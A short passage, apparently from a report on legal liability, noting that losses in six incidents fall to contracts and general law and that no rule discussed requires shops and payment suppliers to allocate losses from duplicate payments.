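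For most of the losses in the six incidents, companies have to rely on their contracts and general law. A contract between the shop and its payment supplier could state who covers the loss if both systems work as specified and the money still goes out twice, but none of the rules discussed here requires such a clause.
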